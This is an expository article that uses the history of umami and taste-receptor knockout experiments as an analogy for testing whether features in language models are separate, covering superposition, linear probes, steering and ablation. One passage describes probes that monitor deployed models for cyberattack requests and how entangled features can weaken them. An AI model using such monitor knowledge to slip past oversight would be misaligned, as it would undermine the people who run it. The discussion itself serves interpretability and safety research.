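# Basic tastes, separate receptors and the test for separate features in learned models

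## What are a basic taste and an internal feature?

Taste is the sense by which an animal detects chemicals dissolved in saliva, mostly with cells on the tongue. Researchers sort its sensations into taste qualities, such as sweet and bitter. Quality is distinct from strength and pleasantness, so weak and strong sugar water have the same quality, whether or not the drinker likes it. A basic taste is a taste quality that no mixture of other qualities can reproduce. For most of the twentieth century, Western scientists usually listed four: sweet, sour, salty and bitter. Most lists now include a fifth, umami, the savoury taste of glutamate. The Japanese chemist Kikunae Ikeda described it in 1909, but it won general acceptance only after biologists found receptors for it.

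Researchers who study artificial neural networks have a similar counting problem. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, and researchers search those lists for features, which are properties of the input or planned output that the numbers represent. They name these features, for example "French text" or "request for malware", but two names may refer to the same thing inside the network, just as having the words "savoury" and "salty" did not settle how many kinds of taste there are. Comparing a tongue to a trained network is only an analogy, but it is useful because in both cases an experimenter can ask what evidence would show that two signals are separate.

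### From a sip of broth to the cortex

Chicken broth contains free glutamate, an amino acid. Hartley, Liem and Keast (2019), in *Umami as an ‘Alimentary’ Taste. A New Perspective on Taste Classification*, explain that protein has almost no taste of its own, but cooking breaks some of it down into amino acids. Chicken also contains inosine monophosphate (IMP), a nucleotide that strengthens the taste of glutamate. Human tasters needed 7.66 millimoles of monosodium glutamate per litre of water to recognise the taste, but only 0.20 millimoles per litre when the water also contained 0.5 millimoles of IMP per litre.

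Saliva carries both substances to the taste buds, clusters of about 100 cells each. The human mouth and throat contain around 5,000 buds (Behrens and Schaefer, 2025, *Bitter taste receptors*). Receptors are proteins that respond to particular substances and start a signal. Some cells in a bud carry the umami receptor, which is a pair of proteins, TAS1R1 and TAS1R3. When glutamate binds to it, a G protein inside the cell splits in two. One part switches on an enzyme, which makes a messenger molecule that releases calcium from a store within the cell. The calcium opens pores that let sodium in, which raises the cell's voltage until it fires. A larger pore then opens and lets out ATP, which excites the nerve fibre next to the cell.

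Three cranial nerves carry the signal to the brainstem. From there it passes to the thalamus and on to the insula and the frontal operculum, the regions of cortex that distinguish taste qualities. Further connections lead to the orbitofrontal cortex, where taste signals combine with signals from the nose.

Most of what people call the taste of broth is flavour, which combines taste with smell, touch and temperature. The aroma reaches the nose through the back of the mouth. Touch and temperature nerves register the liquid's thickness and heat, just as they register the burn of chilli. Taste in the narrow sense is the savoury and slightly salty part that the taste buds detect.

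The other four tastes begin at different proteins. Sweet substances bind to TAS1R2 paired with TAS1R3, which is also part of the umami receptor. Bitter substances bind to a separate family of about 25 receptors. Sourness begins when protons enter a cell through a pore called otopetrin-1. Salt is less well understood. A sodium pore explains why weak salt solutions attract rodents, but *Recent advances in taste transduction and signaling* (Kinnamon and Finger, 2019) describes the mechanism for strong solutions as elusive.

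Kinnamon and Finger also point out that sweet, umami and bitter cells run the same chain of reactions once the receptor has responded, and all of them release ATP. The cells differ in their receptors. A nerve fibre therefore receives the same molecule whether the stimulus is sugar or glutamate, so the quality of the sensation must depend on which cells fired and which fibres they excited. Researchers have long disputed whether each quality has its own fibres or whether the brain compares activity across many fibres that each respond to several qualities.

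### What "basic" means

Hartley and colleagues define a basic taste as one that does not resemble any other basic taste and that no combination of other tastes can produce, which they call perceptual independence. In 2000, Kurihara and Kashiwayanagi proposed a list of criteria that also required the taste to come from common components of food. Later writers added an identified receptor. Hartley and colleagues use seven criteria, which run from a distinct class of substances, through receptors and nerve signals, to an independent perception and a response of the body or a change in behaviour. They doubt that a receptor is enough. It seems odd to speak of a basic taste if a receptor responds to a substance but the person notices nothing distinctive.

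The number of basic tastes depends on the criterion used to define them. If having a receptor on a taste cell were enough, the list could grow to include fat, calcium and several other candidates. In *Basic Taste*, Beauchamp (2019) responds to critics who say the term can't be defined precisely and to others who say there are many more than five basic tastes. Beauchamp recommends treating basic taste as a perceptual concept.

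### Activations, features and directions

Suppose a language model receives the sentence "The soup needs salt". It splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. Each layer of the model then computes a new list for each token from that token's previous list and the lists of the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into probabilities for the next token. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) studied three open models, which have 28, 34 and 48 layers. A token's list at one layer is called an activation, and in a modern model it usually holds thousands of numbers. By the middle layers, the activation for "salt" may also reflect, for instance, that the text is in English, that it concerns cooking and that somebody is complaining.

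Each of those properties is a candidate feature, though researchers have found "feature" about as hard to define as "basic taste". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature. They found this too permissive, because "cat" and "car" look like two features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of them. This objection is close to the old requirement that a basic taste must not be a mixture. The second definition counts only properties that people can understand, which would exclude anything a network had discovered that people had not. The third, which they adopted without much attachment, counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a single unit to it.

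Much of the research assumes that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of possible activations. In symbols, the activation is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …,

where each w is the direction of one feature and each f is the strength of that feature in the current input.

For example, in two dimensions, the direction for "French text" might be (1, 0) and the direction for "cooking" might be (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives their dot product, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. Both lengths are 1, so the cosine is also 0.6. A cosine of 1 means two directions coincide, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they are opposite.

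A French sentence about tax law, with "French" at strength 2 and "cooking" at 0, has the activation (2, 0). The dot product of this activation with the cooking direction is 1.2, which wrongly indicates that the sentence involves cooking. If the cooking direction were (0, 1), the dot product would be 0.

### Reading a feature and changing it

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from a model's activations. To build one, researchers pick a layer, record the activations that the model computes there for many inputs, and train a linear classifier on them to predict some property of the input (*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, 2026). The simplest probe that Kramár, Engels and colleagues tested in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) takes the dot product of one learned list of weights with each token's activation,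 averages the results and compares the average with a threshold. Probes need little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that some now monitor deployed systems for misuse.

Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation while the model is running, to strengthen or weaken the feature. Ong and colleagues find their directions by the standard method of contrasting the average activation on prompts that express a behaviour with the average on prompts that suppress it.

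Ablation means removing something from a model to see what stops working. This can be a single unit or the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats steering and ablation as complementary checks, because if a single direction controls a behaviour, adding it should produce the behaviour and removing it should suppress it.

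The tax-law sentence shows how overlap affects all three operations. Each reading in the table is a dot product with the feature's own direction.

| Operation on the activation (2, 0) | Perpendicular directions | Directions with cosine 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Read "cooking" | 0 | 1.2 |
| Add one unit of "cooking", then read "French" | 2 | 2.6 |
| Ablate "cooking", then read "French" | 2 | 1.28 |

Two features are entangled when reading or changing one also reads or changes the other. According to these readings, the features in the right-hand column of every row are entangled.

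With only two features, a reader can solve this problem by using weights that differ from the feature's own direction. The weights (0, 1.25) give 0 for any purely French activation and exactly 1 for each unit of cooking, and a probe can learn them. This no longer works with a third feature in the same plane. To ignore both of the other features, the weights would have to be perpendicular to two different directions, and in a plane only (0, 0) is perpendicular to both.

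### Superposition

A network may well have to represent more features than it has dimensions. If it stores them all, their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct all five, with negative outputs set to zero. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

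Rarity helps because features interfere only when they occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three directions in a plane at 120° to one another. If one feature is active at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. The filter removes the negative values, and the reconstruction is perfect. If all three features are active at equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0). The activation is also (0, 0) when no feature is active, so no method of reading it can tell the two cases apart.

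The survey by Shi and colleagues also gives a lower limit on the overlap. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared dot products between different directions add up to at least d(d − m)/m. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, that averages at least 9 per feature, compared with 1 for the feature's product with itself. If all the features were active at similar strengths and with random signs, a reading along one feature's direction would contain much more interference than signal. If only one in a thousand were active at a time, interference in the best arrangement would have less than a hundredth of the signal's power. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space also grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

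For these reasons, we should expect some entanglement in a network that stores many rare features, and a claim of clean separation needs evidence. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) notes that this matters for control, because changing one feature disturbs others that share its dimensions. Features can also overlap for reasons other than lack of space. The same paper suggests that a network may place the days of the week in a shared region because it has to represent their order, in which case the overlap is part of what the network has learned. Elhage and colleagues themselves called it very unclear how far the results for toy networks carry over to large models.

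Superposition is the main motivation for the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary has many more directions than the activation has dimensions, so in principle each feature can have its own direction. Researchers don't have to name the features beforehand, but they do choose the size of the dictionary. Shi and colleagues treat its directions as candidates that may not match the features the model uses.

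### When do two names stand for two things?

Two signals can have different names without the system itself keeping them apart, and an observer can also miss a separation that exists. A whole taste bud responds to all five taste qualities, yet Kinnamon and Finger report that each cell inside it responds best to one, so recordings from whole buds alone would hide much of the separation. Looking at single units in a network can mislead in a similar way. If we rotate two perpendicular feature directions by 45°, every unit responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost.

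Signals can also look separate when they are not. Distinct receptors may feed a common route further on, and a probe can find a property that the rest of the network does not use. The stronger claim is that each signal has its own channel, a route from detection to effect that carries one kind of signal and that an experimenter can alter without altering others. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) ask whether features that look distinct in a language model's activations can also be changed independently.

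The answer matters to anyone who monitors a model or tries to correct it. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that now run in public versions of Gemini, the company's language model. These requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble the common and valuable requests of people who defend networks. If "help with an attack" and "talk about security" are largely one feature inside the model, a probe for the first would tend to flag defenders too, and a threshold strict enough to spare them would let attackers through. Ablating that feature's direction to stop the model from assisting attacks could also make the model worse at repairing vulnerable code.

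## How did four basic tastes become five?

People listed tastes long before anyone could look for a receptor, and the lists varied in length. More than two thousand years ago, scholars of the early Han dynasty in China counted five: sweet, sour, salty, bitter and acrid. Aristotle counted seven, keeping the first four and adding astringent, pungent and harsh. Researchers separated taste from smell and touch in the nineteenth century, and by 1942, when the psychologist Edwin Boring reviewed the field, most researchers agreed on four tastes, which were sweet, sour, salty and bitter.

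Robert Erickson, a psychologist at Duke University, argued in *A study of the science of taste* (2008) that such short lists may reflect how people think more than how they taste. He had opposed the idea of basic tastes for more than forty years. Chinese scholars sorted many kinds of experience into fives, he wrote, and people struggle to keep more than about seven unrelated items in mind. That could explain why nobody proposed forty basic tastes, but as the psychologist Alexandra Logue pointed out in a reply, it doesn't explain why there should be exactly four. Nor does it explain why, as Hartley and colleagues found, sweet, sour, salty and bitter stayed on the lists while other tastes came and went.

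### The tongue map and the tetrahedron

In 1901 the German researcher David Hänig measured how sensitive different parts of the tongue are to the four tastes. Sensitivity to sweet was highest at the front, to bitter at the back, and to salty and sour at the sides. The areas of sensitivity overlapped greatly, but textbook illustrators later redrew them as separate zones. This "tongue map" still circulates. *AI for food* (2025), an article about using artificial intelligence to develop foods, presents it as fact and adds a zone for umami in the middle of the tongue.

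Even an accurate map would not have shown how many basic tastes there are, because Hänig tested only the four he started with. If potassium chloride or the amino acid lysine also had its own pattern of sensitivity across the tongue, such a pattern would not show that a taste is basic. According to Erickson, nobody had compared these substances with the four tastes.

In 1916 the psychologist Hans Henning put sweet, sour, salty and bitter at the corners of a tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces. A taste on the edge between salty and sour resembles both, and a taste on a face resembles the three at that face's corners. Researchers still disagree about what Henning meant. Some think he meant that only the corners are real tastes, and that a point on an edge is two of them at once. Erickson read the figure as a continuum, in which a point on an edge is one taste between two others,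 as orange is between red and yellow.

If the four corners are the only tastes, people should notice more than one taste in everything else. Erickson and a colleague tested this in 1980. About 80% of people judged each of the four standard solutions to be a single taste, but about half said the same of other substances. Hydrochloric acid mixed with table salt or a bitter quinine salt seemed as much a single taste as its components did alone. But while about 85% judged a sugar solution to be a single taste, only 39% to 64% did so when it also contained one of the other three standards. Neither reading of Henning fits all these results.

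Rodents can also pick out individual tastes in some mixtures. In another reply to Erickson, the psychologist Milagros Gallo described experiments in which animals first learned to avoid or prefer one taste. The animals were then slow to learn about a second taste if they met it only in a mixture with the first, which implies that they recognised the first taste in the mixture.

### Glutamate from seaweed

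In 1908, eight years before Henning published his figure, Ikeda found a taste that had no corner in it. He was trying to identify what gives Japanese soup stock made from kombu, a seaweed, its taste. *Umami the Fifth Basic Taste* (Kurihara, 2015) describes how he extracted 12 kilograms of dried kombu with water and obtained crystals of glutamic acid, which tasted sour. He neutralised the acid with sodium hydroxide, which gave 30 grams of monosodium glutamate (MSG). Its taste seemed to him different from all four accepted tastes and from any mixture of them, and he named it umami.

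Potassium glutamate and calcium glutamate taste of umami too, so the taste must come from the glutamate, not the sodium. But a pure substance can have a mixed taste. People describe proline, a single amino acid, as mostly sweet and bitter. To show that umami was not a mixture of the other tastes, someone had to compare it with them.

Other Japanese chemists found two more umami substances, both nucleotides. In 1913 Ikeda's pupil Kodama identified inosinate (IMP) in dried bonito, a fish that cooks also use for stock. In 1957 Kuninaka identified guanylate, which is plentiful in dried shiitake mushrooms. Kuninaka also discovered by accident how strongly these substances interact with glutamate. He tasted inosinate, which was weak, and then glutamate, which was stronger. When he went back to the inosinate without rinsing his mouth, it tasted very strong, because some glutamate was still on his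 tongue. In people, the response to a mixture of the two is about eight times as large as to glutamate alone. Cooks had long used this effect by combining kombu with bonito, or beef with onions and tomatoes.

### Why Western scientists resisted

Many European and American scientists regarded glutamate, with some reason, as a "flavour enhancer" that had no taste of its own. MSG in plain water tastes weak and rather unpleasant, though it improves soup. English had no settled word for the taste, and people have called it meaty, savoury, brothy or delicious. Some describe it as a feeling in the mouth, which would make it partly touch. Hartley and colleagues also note that maize, red grapes and tomatoes contain a lot of free glutamate, yet people do not usually describe them as tasting of umami.

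The sodium in MSG caused a more technical problem. When physiologists recorded from single nerve fibres, every fibre that responded to MSG also responded to table salt, so the sodium could explain the whole response. The synergy with nucleotides might have distinguished MSG from salt, but it was small in laboratory rats, where adding inosinate increased the nerve response only about 1.7 times. The American *Journal of Food Science* published Yamaguchi's study of the synergy in 1967, so Kurihara exaggerates in recalling that no American or European journal would accept an original paper on umami taste during this period.

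In 1982 Japanese researchers founded an organisation for the study of umami, which then held an international symposium in Hawaii. Yamaguchi presented a study there of how similar 21 taste stimuli are. In a plot where distance stands for dissimilarity, sweet, sour, salty and bitter lay at the corners of a tetrahedron, much as in Henning's figure. A mixture of the four should lie on or inside the tetrahedron, but umami lay outside. Researchers also confirmed that umami substances do not strengthen any of the four tastes, so "enhancer" is a poor description of them.

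The statistician Michael Lavine, in a reply to Erickson, warned that the number of groups plots of this kind appear to show depends on choices such as whether to rescale the data. This warning affects Yamaguchi's argument less, because the argument depends on the position of one taste and not on the number of groups. But it assumes that a mixture always lies between its components.

Recordings from other animals then weakened the sodium objection. Ninomiya and Funakoshi found nerve fibres in mice that responded to MSG but only weakly to table salt. Baylis and Rolls found cells in the taste cortex of macaques that responded best to glutamate. Dogs showed a synergy as large as the human one, and Kurihara reports that amiloride, a drug that blocks the response to sodium, did not reduce it. Umami therefore had both perceptual and nerve evidence in its favour before the receptor experiments brought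 general acceptance.

### Which criteria does umami meet?

Whether that evidence made umami "basic" depended on the criterion. In *Criteria for basic tastes and other sensory primaries* (2008), James Cutting took three criteria from the study of colour. Primaries should produce all the other sensations when mixed, receptors or nerve pathways should be tuned to them, and their names should have a long history. Cutting thought only the last clearly supported the four traditional tastes. Kurihara also required a basic taste to be perceptually independent, and concluded that umami qualified.

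The strongest evidence that umami is a basic taste is biological. Umami has its own receptor, though that receptor shares a part with the sweet receptor, and some nerve fibres and brain cells respond more to umami than to salt.

Hartley and colleagues think umami fails only one of their seven criteria, perceptual independence. Much of their evidence comes from people who are not very sensitive to glutamate. In several studies, 21% to 28% of people had trouble telling MSG from table salt at the same concentration, 29 millimoles per litre. Among French, German and Norwegian participants, 3% to 5% could not tell them apart at all. Among less sensitive people in the French study, those who needed more salt to taste it also tended to need more MSG (a correlation of 0.75), which suggests that they were tasting only the sodium in the MSG.

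This is weak evidence against independence, since some colour-blind people confuse red and green even though they are different colours. A more serious difficulty is that experimenters can't present umami entirely by itself, because glutamate tastes of umami only when paired with something like sodium or potassium, each of which adds its own taste.

The mixing criterion is harder to apply to taste than to colour. In the early 1950s the chemist Richard Warren tried to match the taste of instant coffee with one bitter and one sour substance. The tasters wore nose clamps and worked in dim red light so that they could not use smell or colour. Magnesium sulphate and hydrochloric acid gave a poor match because their tastes came on too quickly. Substances with heavier molecules gave an acceptable match. Erickson replied that there were very few such successes.

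Umami can be an ingredient in mixtures of this kind. Fuke and Konosu reproduced the taste of snow crab from pure chemicals, then left out one component at a time. The mixture lost its delicious taste without the umami substances. If no combination of the four traditional tastes can produce umami, those four do not meet the mixing criterion as a set.

Researchers also disagree about what names show about taste. Cutting excluded umami from the basic tastes because it has no long-established name in the West. The language researchers Asifa Majid and Stephen Levinson thought umami probably was basic. In their reply to Erickson, they argued that vocabulary can tell us about perception if the same pattern recurs in unrelated languages. Languages that use one word for two tastes often combine sour with bitter. English speakers have separate words for sour and bitter, but they also confuse the two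 when naming the tastes of solutions. They do not confuse sweet with bitter.

### Erickson's test

Erickson thought this disagreement revealed a deeper problem. Nobody had defined "basic taste" in a way that an experiment could contradict, so supporters could fit any result to the idea. He also complained that researchers left out control groups. If they test a taste neuron with only four substances, it will almost inevitably respond best to one of them. Someone who tested hearing with only four tones, say at 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 hertz, could sort auditory neurons into four groups, but that would not show that there are four basic tones.

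To demonstrate a control, Erickson tested one common definition, that basic tastes can account for other tastes and nonbasic ones cannot. He divided 122 students into six groups and asked them to account for the tastes of ten substances in percentages. One group used the words sweet, sour, salty and bitter. Another used solutions of sucrose, hydrochloric acid, table salt and quinine as standards. The other four groups each used two to five substances that nobody considered basic, such as proline and lysine. The group using words, for example, rated table salt as 75.6% salty, 5.8% bitter, 2.8% sour and 0.3% sweet, which left 15.5% of its taste unexplained.

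| Standards | Students | Average share of taste accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Four basic words | 31 | 69% |
| Four basic solutions | 26 | 84% |
| Two nonbasic substances | 22 | 62% |
| Three nonbasic substances | 18 | 81% |
| Four nonbasic substances | 12 | 73% |
| Five nonbasic substances | 13 | 78% |

The nonbasic substances did about as well as the basic ones, and Erickson concluded that the definition was false. When he asked some of the students to describe the nonbasic substances freely, about 35% of their words were not among the basic four, including "chalk" and "ginger ale".

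Patricia Di Lorenzo and Jen-Yung Chen replied that the nonbasic substances were not independent of the basic ones. Proline tastes partly sweet, so a student who used it to account for sucrose was still relying on sweetness. Erickson had anticipated this objection and wrote that one could just as well say the basic tastes work because they are made up of nonbasic ones. A surveyor can describe any position by its distances north and east, or by its distances north-east and north-west. Both systems can describe every position, so that ability doesn't make either one special.

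Other replies questioned the measurements. Logue observed that the four basic solutions had the highest score of any group and that Erickson reported no statistical tests. The philosopher David Hilbert objected that matching a taste to words is a different task from matching it to solutions, so one can't serve as a control for the other. He also saw no problem in the extra words, since a taste can have its own name and still be a mixture. David Booth looked at which pairs of substances resembled each other most: sucrose and proline, table salt and MSG, and quinine and ammonium chloride. He took this as support for the traditional four tastes and argued that MSG was a combination of them, which would mean that umami is not a separate basic taste.

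Erickson's own data give the best reason to doubt the test. With two nonbasic standards, each accounted for 31% of a taste on average. The share fell to 26% with three standards, 18% with four and 16% with five. If the standards were fixed ingredients of the tastes, these shares should have stayed the same. Erickson suggested that the students were trying to reach a total near 100% with whatever standards they had. Many had also learned at school that there are four basic tastes. If people adjust their answers to bring the total near 100% for any set of standards, the totals are weak evidence about which set is right.

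Erickson's complaint about definitions doesn't depend on this experiment. The neuroscientist Thomas Scott conceded that nobody had a clear definition and that the evidence for basic tastes was "flimsy". He defended the idea as a convenient way to organise research that had led to rapid discoveries, and said few supporters had ever required basic tastes to produce all other tastes. Erickson answered that if scientists could not define the concept better, they should drop it.

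### Four basic tastes and an "alimentary" class

Beauchamp's perceptual definition keeps four basic tastes, and possibly a fifth, as the building blocks of everything people taste. The evidence includes modern experiments and ancient Chinese, Indian and Greek writings. Erickson had offered another explanation for this agreement across centuries. Any culture would want words for salt and for telling pleasant sweet foods from sour or bitter ones, so the four words may have lasted because they are useful, whether or not the tastes are irreducible.

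Hartley and colleagues also keep the traditional four, but for a different reason. Sweet, sour, salty and bitter help a person decide at once whether to swallow food or spit it out. They argue that umami and fat matter more after swallowing, and propose a separate class of "alimentary" tastes for them. The gut contains glutamate receptors, and in some studies people who ate soup with MSG became hungry again more slowly than people who ate it without. In another study, an umami substance delivered directly into the small intestine reduced hunger on its own, while sweet and bitter substances did not.

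The division is imprecise. Infants preferred soup with MSG to the same soup without it, so umami seems to affect whether people accept food. The results on fullness are also mixed. The proposal classifies tastes by what they do for the body, and a taste that matters mainly after swallowing could still be irreducible.

### Candidates for a sixth taste

None of the later candidates has joined the usual list. The review *Mouthfeel of Food and Beverages* (2025) still gives five as the typical number. It mentions proposals to add fat, calcium, starch and metallic tastes, and notes that researchers dispute whether metallic belongs on the list.

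Perceptual independence rules out kokumi, a Japanese term for a rich, full taste, because the peptides responsible for it have little taste of their own and instead strengthen umami, sweet and salty tastes. Ammonium chloride, which Scandinavians add to salty liquorice, also seems to lack an independent taste. *The proton channel OTOP1 is a sensor for the taste of ammonium chloride* (Liang, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) cites a description of its taste as bitter, salty and a little sour. This suggests a mixture, though a matching test like Warren's would be better evidence. People can taste fat and calcium at high enough concentrations, but Hartley and colleagues doubt that either sensation is clearly distinct.

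Some of these candidates have a stronger case if having a receptor is enough to make a taste basic. Researchers have linked fat taste to a receptor called CD36, and kokumi peptides activate the calcium-sensing receptor. Ammonium has no receptor of its own and acts on otopetrin-1, the channel that detects sourness. Liang and colleagues found that ammonia enters a sour cell and makes its interior less acidic, which draws protons in through the channel. In mice without a working channel, sour cells no longer fired in response to ammonium. The mice still avoided strong ammonium solutions, and lost this aversion completely only when they also lacked a gene needed for sweet, bitter and umami cells, so at least two kinds of cell seem to contribute to the taste. Changing one amino acid in the channel greatly reduced its response to ammonium but barely changed its response to acid, so the two stimuli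 act on it somewhat differently.

*Differential Effect of TRPV1 Modulators on Neural and Behavioral Responses to Taste Stimuli* (2024) mentions a suggestion that ammonium may be a distinct taste, but its nerve recordings are evidence against a separate response to either ammonium or calcium. Capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, altered the responses to ammonium, calcium and potassium salts in similar ways, which suggests that all three enter cells through the same unselective channel.

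Fat is the strongest candidate if we judge basic tastes by whether languages have words for them. Majid and Levinson, replying to Erickson, reported that Tzeltal speakers in Mexico, people on Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea and speakers of many Algonquian languages in North America have words for a fatty taste. The case for fat is therefore strong if a basic taste needs only a receptor and widespread names, but weak if people must also notice a clearly distinct taste.

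## What did the receptor experiments show?

Tasters' judgements and nerve recordings gave good reasons to think that umami differs from the other four basic tastes, but they could not show what in the mouth causes the difference. Once biologists found taste receptors, they could remove one from a mouse, put it back or move it to another kind of cell, and see which tastes changed. Almost all of these experiments used mice, whose sense of umami differs slightly from a person's.

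### Two candidate receptors

Glutamate also carries signals between nerve cells in the brain, which has many kinds of receptor for it. Nirupa Chaudhari, Stephen Roper and their colleagues therefore looked for these receptors in the tongues of rats. According to Kurihara, they found several kinds that were not concentrated in taste buds, and one, mGluR4, in the taste buds themselves.

The taste-bud form of mGluR4 lacks about half of the part that normally sticks out of the cell, and it is about 100 times less sensitive to glutamate than the brain form. Its lower sensitivity makes it better suited to tasting food, because the brain form responds to millionths of a mole per litre and many foods would activate it fully. Rodents begin to taste glutamate at 1 to 3 millimoles per litre, which is close to the concentration that activates the shortened form. Nucleotides such as IMP typically strengthen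 the umami taste of glutamate, but they do not strengthen the shortened form's response, so this receptor could explain only part of the taste.

The other candidate came from a family of three taste-cell proteins, T1R1, T1R2 and T1R3 (short for TAS1R1 and so on). Biologists already knew that T1R2 and T1R3 together detect sweet substances. In 2002 two groups tested T1R1 with T1R3 by putting the genes for both into human embryonic kidney cells, along with a G protein that works with almost any receptor and a calcium-sensitive dye. If a substance activated the receptor, the cells released calcium, which changed the dye's glow.

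Nelson, Chandrashekar and colleagues tested the mouse proteins T1R1 and T1R3 in *An amino-acid taste receptor*. Neither protein responded on its own. Together they responded to most of the 20 standard amino acids in the L form, the form found in proteins, but not to the mirror-image D form. IMP had no effect alone, but adding 2.5 millimoles per litre cut the amount of amino acid needed for a response at least tenfold. IMP had no effect on the sweet receptor's responses.

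The human pair behaved more like human umami taste. Li, Staszewski and colleagues (2002) found in *Human receptors for sweet and umami taste* that it responded to glutamate. Adding a little IMP (0.2 millimoles per litre) reduced the glutamate concentration needed for a half-maximal response 30-fold, and had a similar effect on the lowest concentration that four human tasters could detect. CMP, a nucleotide that does not strengthen umami taste, did not strengthen the receptor's response either. The human sweet receptor responded to every sweet substance they tried, including six sugars, two sweet proteins and seven synthetic sweeteners. None of the sweet substances they tried on the umami receptor activated it, even though the two receptors share T1R3.

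These tests show what a receptor can detect, but not whether an animal relies on it. The signals were also weak, with only about 5% of cells with the human receptor responding to glutamate, and about 10% when IMP was present. The rat receptor did not respond to L-AP4, a compound that seems to taste like glutamate to rodents. Li and colleagues thought either the test was at fault or rodents had another umami receptor. Nelson and colleagues were puzzled that the mouse receptor responded to so many amino acids when some of them attract mice and others repel them.

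In *Two Distinct Determinants of Ligand Specificity in T1R1/T1R3 (the Umami Taste Receptor)* (2013), Toda, Nakagita and colleagues tested 17 amino acids on the human and mouse versions of the receptor. The human receptor responded most to glutamate and aspartate, while the mouse receptor responded much more to several others, such as alanine and serine. Human T1R1 paired with mouse T1R3 kept the human preference, so T1R1 determines it. They traced the difference to 12 positions in the protein. What researchers call umami in mice is therefore closer to a general taste for amino acids, and a result about it may not hold for the savoury taste that Ikeda described.

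### Removing one protein at a time

To find out which proteins an animal needs for taste, the laboratories of Charles Zuker in San Diego and Nicholas Ryba at the US National Institutes of Health bred three kinds of knockout mice, each without one of the T1R proteins. They recorded from the nerves that serve the tongue and also measured licking. In the licking test, described in *Coding of Sweet, Bitter, and Umami Tastes* (Zhang, Hoon and colleagues, 2003), a hungry or thirsty mouse gets five seconds at a spout, and the experimenters compare its licking rate with its rate for water. This leaves little time for what happens after swallowing to influence the mouse.

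Mice without T1R1 lost umami but kept sweet, while mice without T1R2 lost sweet but kept umami. This pattern, in which each of two interventions harms a different ability and spares the other, is called a double dissociation. It is better evidence of separate receptors than a single loss. If the laboratories had removed only T1R1, umami might have disappeared because it was the weaker taste and any damage would have affected it first. The T1R2 result rules out that explanation, because umami survived when sweet was lost.

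Mice without T1R3 lost both tastes, as expected if both receptors need it. Macmillan's *Evidence for a heterodimeric sweet receptor*, a textbook figure based on these experiments, compares how fast mice with different sets of T1R genes licked sugar water. Only mice with both T1R2 and T1R3 responded fully.

A similar knockout occurred naturally in cats. A mutation in an ancestor of the cat family disabled T1R2, and *Common Sense about Taste* (Yarmolinsky, Zuker and Ryba, 2009) uses this to explain why cats are indifferent to sugar.

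Removing T1R3, the part that the sweet and umami receptors share, eliminates both tastes, but a natural variant of T1R3 weakens sweet taste without affecting umami. Some strains of mice are about five times less sensitive than others to sucrose and saccharin because their T1R3 differs in two amino acids, yet they respond normally to the taste of amino acids. Nelson and colleagues made both versions of T1R3 in kidney cells and found that the version from the less sensitive strains still joined to T1R1 and T1R2. It worked normally with T1R1 but poorly with T1R2.

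Knockout mice grow up without the protein, so their taste system might have developed abnormally. *A photoactivatable Cre-loxP system for spatiotemporal genetic manipulation in mouse taste buds* (2026) reduces this worry. The researchers bred mice in which blue light deletes the T1R3 gene, and switched on the light only after the mice had grown. These mice licked sucrose and MSG less than untreated mice did. They still licked more than mice that had never had T1R3, probably because the light did not delete the gene in every cell.

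### Breaking the shared machinery and repairing part of it

Zhang and colleagues disabled the enzyme PLCβ2 in one group of mice and the sodium pore TRPM5 in another. Both are parts of the chain of reactions that sweet, umami and bitter cells share. TRPM5 was present in about half of all taste cells, including every cell with a T1R protein or a bitter receptor. (Zhang and colleagues concluded that calcium does not open TRPM5, and Kinnamon and Finger later wrote that it does, but the experiment doesn't depend on who is right.)

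In mice without TRPM5, the taste nerve did not respond significantly to any of the 9 sweet substances, 10 amino acids or 6 bitter substances tested. Responses to salt and acid were normal. Removing PLCβ2 had the same effect on the nerve, though these mice may have kept a slight attraction to very strong sweet solutions. Anyone who counted tastes that disappear together as one taste would have concluded that sweet, umami and bitter are the same taste.

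Some biologists thought that single taste cells responded to sweet, bitter and umami. Zhang and colleagues tested this by restoring the enzyme PLCβ2 only in cells with bitter receptors. They attached a working copy of its gene to a stretch of DNA that is active only in those cells, and bred it into mice that otherwise lacked the enzyme. The mice should regain all three tastes if those cells detected all three, but only bitter if the cells detected only bitter.

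The repair restored only the mice's ability to taste bitter. They avoided bitter substances as strongly as normal mice did, over the same range of concentrations, and their nerve responses to bitter recovered too. Their responses to sweet substances and amino acids did not improve.

| Mice | Sweet | Umami | Bitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without T1R1 | kept | lost | kept |
| Without T1R2 | lost | kept | kept |
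| Without T1R3 | lost | lost | kept |
| Without PLCβ2 | lost | lost | lost |
| With PLCβ2 in bitter cells only | lost | lost | kept |

The table gives the results from Zuker and Ryba's laboratories and leaves out small remnants.

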